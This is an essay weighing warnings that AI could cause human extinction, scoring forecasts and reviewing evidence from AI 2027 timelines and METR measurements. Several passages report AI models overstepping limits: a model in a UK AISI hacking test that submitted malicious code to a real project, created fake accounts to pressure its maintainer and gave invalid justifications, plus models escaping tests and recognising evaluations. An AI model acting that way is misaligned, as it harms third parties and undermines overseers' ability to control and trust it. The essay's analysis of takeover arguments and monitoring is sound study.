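On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years of research there and at OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post on X, where he wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come "in the next few years".

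Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, gave shorter deadlines. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him in September on the risk of losing control. By November, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months.

| Speaker | Event | Probability | Deadline |
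|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | "Could" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | More than 10% | September 2036 |
| Marks, September 2026 | Extinction or "similarly bad outcomes" | "Could" | "The next few years" |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "Irreversible loss of control" | "Meaningful risk" | "The very near term" |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Not stated in the summary | May to November 2027 |

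Only Hubinger gave a number, more than 10%, and many headlines dropped the "more than". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers current risks low, and presents the 10% as the risk without proper safeguards. Hubinger's post did not include that condition. With it, someone who expects good safeguards could accept the figure and still think extinction very unlikely.

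Coxon was mainly describing what his colleagues believe. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that some colleagues do believe it, but all three men are from one company and share an argument, so their statements count as one warning. Coxon has not set out the argument in detail. The fullest version is in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that developers cannot choose exactly what aims an AI system ends up with after training. They also argue that a system much more capable than people would pursue its aims by taking resources that people need, and that nobody could stop it.

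### The critics' case

The science writer Philip Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. But in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10%, a figure that seems "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to an OpenAI model that had recently hacked its way out of a test. Ball replies that anyone who read the news could have told that story. He also worries that talk of extinction hides the harm AI already does through fraud, deepfakes and child abuse images.

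In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball observes that such warnings go back at least to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argues that the AI industry has taught the public to treat its engineers as geniuses who alone understand what they build. Interviewers then ask them how frightened people should be, but not whether building a chatbot makes someone an authority on the end of the world.

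Gold (2026) similarly argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

Gary Marcus objects to the last step of the argument. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts Coxon's account of what people at the companies think, but sees little reason to trust their knowledge outside their technical work. He writes that even if machines became superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how they would kill everyone, since people are numerous, spread out and resourceful, and would fight back. Marcus says he has never seen anyone in Coxon's camp treat this question with sophistication, and he found the relevant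 part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak. He adds that a decade of such warnings has mostly helped AI companies raise money.

These objections justify trusting Hubinger's figure much less than a weather forecaster's 10%, but not replacing it with zero, which has no track record either. Marcus's point about the last step is the hardest to answer, though it is weaker against Christiano's warning, because people could permanently lose control of AI without all dying.

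The suspicion that these warnings are advertising is easier to check. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. That removes one motive for him to exaggerate, but Hubinger and Marks still worked there.

### What ten quiet years would show

A steady 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year. Three quiet years would multiply the odds that Hubinger's figure is right, rather than one near zero, by 0.9^0.3, or about 0.97. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely would still give his a 49% chance of being right in September 2029.

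Waiting the full ten years would hardly help. Suppose belief in a forecast starts at 50%, and the rival view is that the risk is near zero. The table shows how far that belief should fall if everyone is still alive at the forecast's deadline.

| Chance of extinction by the deadline | Belief in the forecast afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

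The second row is close to a view that the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) mentions in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He says that some circles would not call a 30% chance of extinction within five years an extreme position. People who hold this view should lose some confidence in it if 2031 arrives without a catastrophe, but not much.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly builds a better version of itself. If he remembers this correctly, the forecast had failed by 2024, but it was about a capability rather than extinction.

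If Hubinger is right that the risk is low now, it is probably not steady either. Suppose he puts 1 percentage point of the 10 in the first three years and 9 in the other seven. Three quiet years would then lower the odds only slightly, multiplying them by 0.99, and, as with the drug, would not make the next years safer. The chance of extinction in the remaining seven years would be 9 in 99, or 9.1%, compared with 7.1% if the risk were steady.

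Survivors can never score an extinction forecast as fulfilled, and this spoils even a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is p and announces q. The only penalty anyone will ever calculate is q², the Brier penalty when extinction does not happen, and it arrives with probability 1 − p. The expected visible penalty is therefore:

(1 − p) × q²

This penalty is lowest when q is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. The forecasts can be scored only if people survive, so a sceptic's 1% will always score better than Hubinger's 10%. The sceptic will get a penalty of 0.0001, and Hubinger will get 0.01.

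Some philosophers go further and say that survival is no evidence at all, because no one could observe a world where everyone had died. The formula above treats survival as evidence, but for a forecast of 10% the two views lead to nearly the same conclusion.

### Did the early steps happen?

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, three things should appear well before any catastrophe:

1. AI systems should become more capable quickly.
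2. Some of them should pursue results that nobody wanted, or use means that nobody allowed.
3. Developers should find this behaviour hard to correct.

**Capability.** METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best model in March 2025, that was about an hour. METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with the length doubling about every 3.6 months.

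These are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models more easily on such tasks than on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A takeover would presumably require good judgement as well as coding skill.

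The first step has largely happened, but it does little to show whether powerful AI would cause extinction. Suppose three people held views that seemed equally likely at the start. One expected catastrophe and gave rapid progress a 90% chance. Another expected AI to become powerful and remain safe, and gave rapid progress an 80% chance. The third expected AI to stall and gave it 10%. After rapid progress, the probabilities of their views are 50%, 44% and 6%, so the third is now unlikely, but the first is only slightly more likely than the second.

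**Unwanted behaviour.** The second step separates them better. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had given the model internet access, and the safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

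Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, and it gave invalid justifications for going ahead. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

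This is good evidence that a capable model can use forbidden means to reach a goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires. It is weaker evidence that a model has aims of its own, because Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task AISI had set. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise describes the problem as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

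The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes on the earlier OpenAI incident, blames the people more than the model. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and left a route to the internet open. She is right that better security would have prevented the break-in, but the lack of it doesn't explain why the model used that route.

The measured rate of such behaviour depends on which occasions are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records of its models at work, which found four cases of unauthorised access to real systems. That is about 1 in 120 million, compared with 9 in 43, or 21%, in AISI's test. In most of the 481 million records, the model probably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to break into anything, while AISI's figure comes from one exercise that supplied both. Neither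 figure is the rate for ordinary use. A useful rate would count only the occasions when a model could have done harm and stood to gain from it.

The evidence on correction, the third step, is mixed. Anthropic had described both underlying problems in earlier reports on its models but had not removed them by July. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same exercise, but models sometimes recognise tests, so good results are weaker evidence.

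In the stronger form of this step, a model prevents people from correcting it or switching it off. Mitchell points out that OpenAI's staff could have switched off the model at any time if they had been watching. Nothing in Anthropic's or AISI's incidents shows that people were unable to stop a model.

So the first step has happened, the second has partly happened, and the third has happened only in a weak form. This is more than a sceptic in 2020 would have expected, and it moderately supports the argument up to this point. It does not answer Marcus's objection, because no incident in a test can show how a machine would kill everyone.

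### Does the argument fit today's systems?

Yudkowsky developed much of his argument in the 2000s, before today's language models existed. Many people then imagined that programmers would write down an AI's goal, and feared they would write the wrong one. Today's models first learn to predict human writing, and so absorb a great deal about what people value. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers can also inspect and adjust every number inside a model, which nobody can do to a human brain. On their view, a fear that made sense for the older designs does not apply to the new ones.

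In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, Gowers made a simpler objection, that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He is still very uncertain about the risk, but he now counts his old arguments among those that people think of first, before they have heard the usual replies. One reply is that it doesn't matter whether a system has wants if it acts as though it does. Mythos 5, for example, attacked a real project to get protected data, and we can see that without settling whether it wanted the data.

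The AISI experiments also bear on the newer objection, with some evidence for each side. Belrose and Pope would expect a model trained on human writing to know that attacking a stranger is harmful, and Mythos 5 gave that answer when asked. But the same model often attacked anyway, which fits Yudkowsky's longstanding reply that knowing what people value is different from acting on it.

Since 2023, developers have also come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a result. This kind of training is closer than text prediction to the original argument's picture of a machine that pursues a goal. I think the critics are right that the argument described a different kind of system, but the difference is now smaller.

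### "AI 2027" and its changing dates

A forecast of when AI will reach a certain ability is easier to score than a forecast of extinction. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone by 2030.

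In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in the scenario's first year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, they wrote, the final advance would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the 65% estimate to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would give roughly August 2027 to late 2028.

Their forecasts have moved in both directions since the scenario appeared.

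| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | By the end of 2027 |
| About January 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its human researchers | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
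| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

The milestones differ, so the dates do not form a single series. But they clearly don't follow the pattern of the engineer's dam, where every new forecast pushed the failure further away. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. One reason was that new measurements had led Kokotajlo to expect task lengths to double every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the task length he thought an automated programmer would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him, which is a much looser reason. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what task length would be enough, and added other methods.

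The November change depends heavily on a single estimate. METR had judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the world 5 months *ahead* of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's November warning as another reaction to METR's report, so the two warnings are not independent.

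We can test the new date soon. Suppose "likely" means 60%, and a sceptic gives the automated researcher a 10% chance of arriving in 2027. Someone evenly split between the two views should give the forecasters' view an 86% chance of being right if the researcher arrives that year, but only 31% if it doesn't. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Because they stated this condition beforehand, they could fairly cite it if the forecast fails, but they should say now how large a slowdown would count.

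### A date for thinking again

In 2025 a writer named Valentine posted *Consider chilling out in 2028* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI. He suggested that if the situation still felt much the same in 2028, people there should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He suspected that some of the dread came from the people themselves rather than from the evidence. People with that kind of dread would keep feeling that disaster was close, however many years passed.

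Choosing a date in advance makes sense for the same reason that the dam's owners should write down when they will look at the crack again. It is especially useful in a community whose members share friends, jobs and arguments, because they may find it hard to change their minds one at a time.

The test is too vague, because two people can easily disagree about whether a situation "feels" the same. By METR's measure of task length, the situation has already changed a great deal. Survival until 2028 would also be strong evidence only against predictions of disaster by then.

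In a better test, people would state which results should change their minds. If the task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 350 hours by the end of 2027, or nearly nine working weeks. If it is still below 60 hours by then, the forecast of an automated researcher in 2027 will almost certainly have failed too, and people who relied on it should expect a much later date. If task lengths do reach 350 hours, but models break rules far less often than in 2026 when they have the opportunity, the part of the argument about control will be seriously weakened. Rapid progress with more frequent and more serious incidents would be a reason to worry more.

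### Prevention and concealment

Safeguards can't explain why everyone is still alive. If Hubinger is right that the risk is currently low, there has been little danger of extinction for them to prevent. And no government or company has stopped the development of stronger models.

Prevention could begin to explain why smaller incidents are absent. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests in the summer while they added monitoring and other protections. If there are fewer break-ins in 2027, the companies will probably credit these changes. Better containment would reduce break-ins even if the models were as likely to try to break rules as before, so investigators would need to test containment and behaviour separately.

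Concealment is more plausible here than it was for Y2K, because the companies control most of the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, that OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and that an outside investigation in August found it was worse than the company had implied. These writers are not neutral, but if their account is right, the gap of about two months shows that serious incidents can stay hidden for a while.

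Anthropic's own search shows that a check can miss incidents even when no one is hiding them. The company first scanned about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of records that included a fourth, from January 2026, which it found in August. The search of 481 million records then found the same four and nothing else as serious.

That wider search is a fairly good check. A search that caught only half of such incidents would have had about a 6% chance of finding all four. But Anthropic knew about those four when it designed the search, and it used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that the first stage had flagged. A reviewer from the same family of models may share the blind spots of the model under review.

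Outsiders have had more access since then, but readers still can't check much for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. This is far better than Madoff's arrangement, in which even the inspectors saw only what he gave them. But the estimate behind the November change to the "AI 2027" dates still depends on evidence the public has not seen.

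These gaps are a reason to give outside evaluators more access, but they are not evidence of a hidden catastrophe. Nobody has pointed to a specific discrepancy that would suggest one.

### The forecasters' records

Yudkowsky has been warning about AI for longer than almost anyone, and he thinks catastrophe is much more likely than Hubinger does. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought many people were adopting Yudkowsky's pessimism without checking how well Yudkowsky had predicted other things.

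Two of Garfinkel's examples are predictions that clearly failed. Around 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, which means building machines from individual molecules, to threaten humanity with extinction by about 2010. In 2001, he thought his small organisation might build an AI more capable than people, probably by around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's other examples are more debatable, such as Yudkowsky's confidence that a small group could suddenly overtake the rest of the world without much computing power.

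Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the early predictions and had publicly rejected much of his thinking from that period. They also objected that a list of mistakes is not a track record, because it leaves out his successes. Garfinkel later made corrections to the post. Both replies are fair, but the early failures still belong on the form under their original dates. They are better evidence of how confident Yudkowsky was when he was young than of whether an argument he developed afterwards is sound.

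One later forecast can be scored. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave it 8%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question that year in a tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on political and economic questions. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

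| Forecaster | Probability | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 1.83 |
| Tournament specialists | 8.6% | 2.45 |
| Christiano | 8% | 2.53 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 3.77 |

Everyone thought the result unlikely, but Yudkowsky was the least wrong. A single question can't establish skill, and someone who always expects rapid progress will do well whenever it happens.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. This counts against Ball's claim that working in the industry makes people less reliable, at least about what AI will soon be able to do. Todd has argued since early 2025 that human-level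 AI could arrive by 2030, so he had an interest in the result, but he also reported that his own figures had been too low.

Even specialists who expect rapid progress can misjudge its pace, and then misjudge their own errors. In January 2026 the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, well inside the range of 15 to 40 hours that she had originally thought likely. The comparison is rough because the tasks had become harder by then, but her January forecast looks more accurate than she thought in March.

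We can't tell from these scores who is right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Three years later the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more, but they were about equally accurate across all subjects. The institute also found no relationship between people's accuracy on these near-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was. Removing the worst forecasters would therefore have left the disagreement about extinction almost unchanged.
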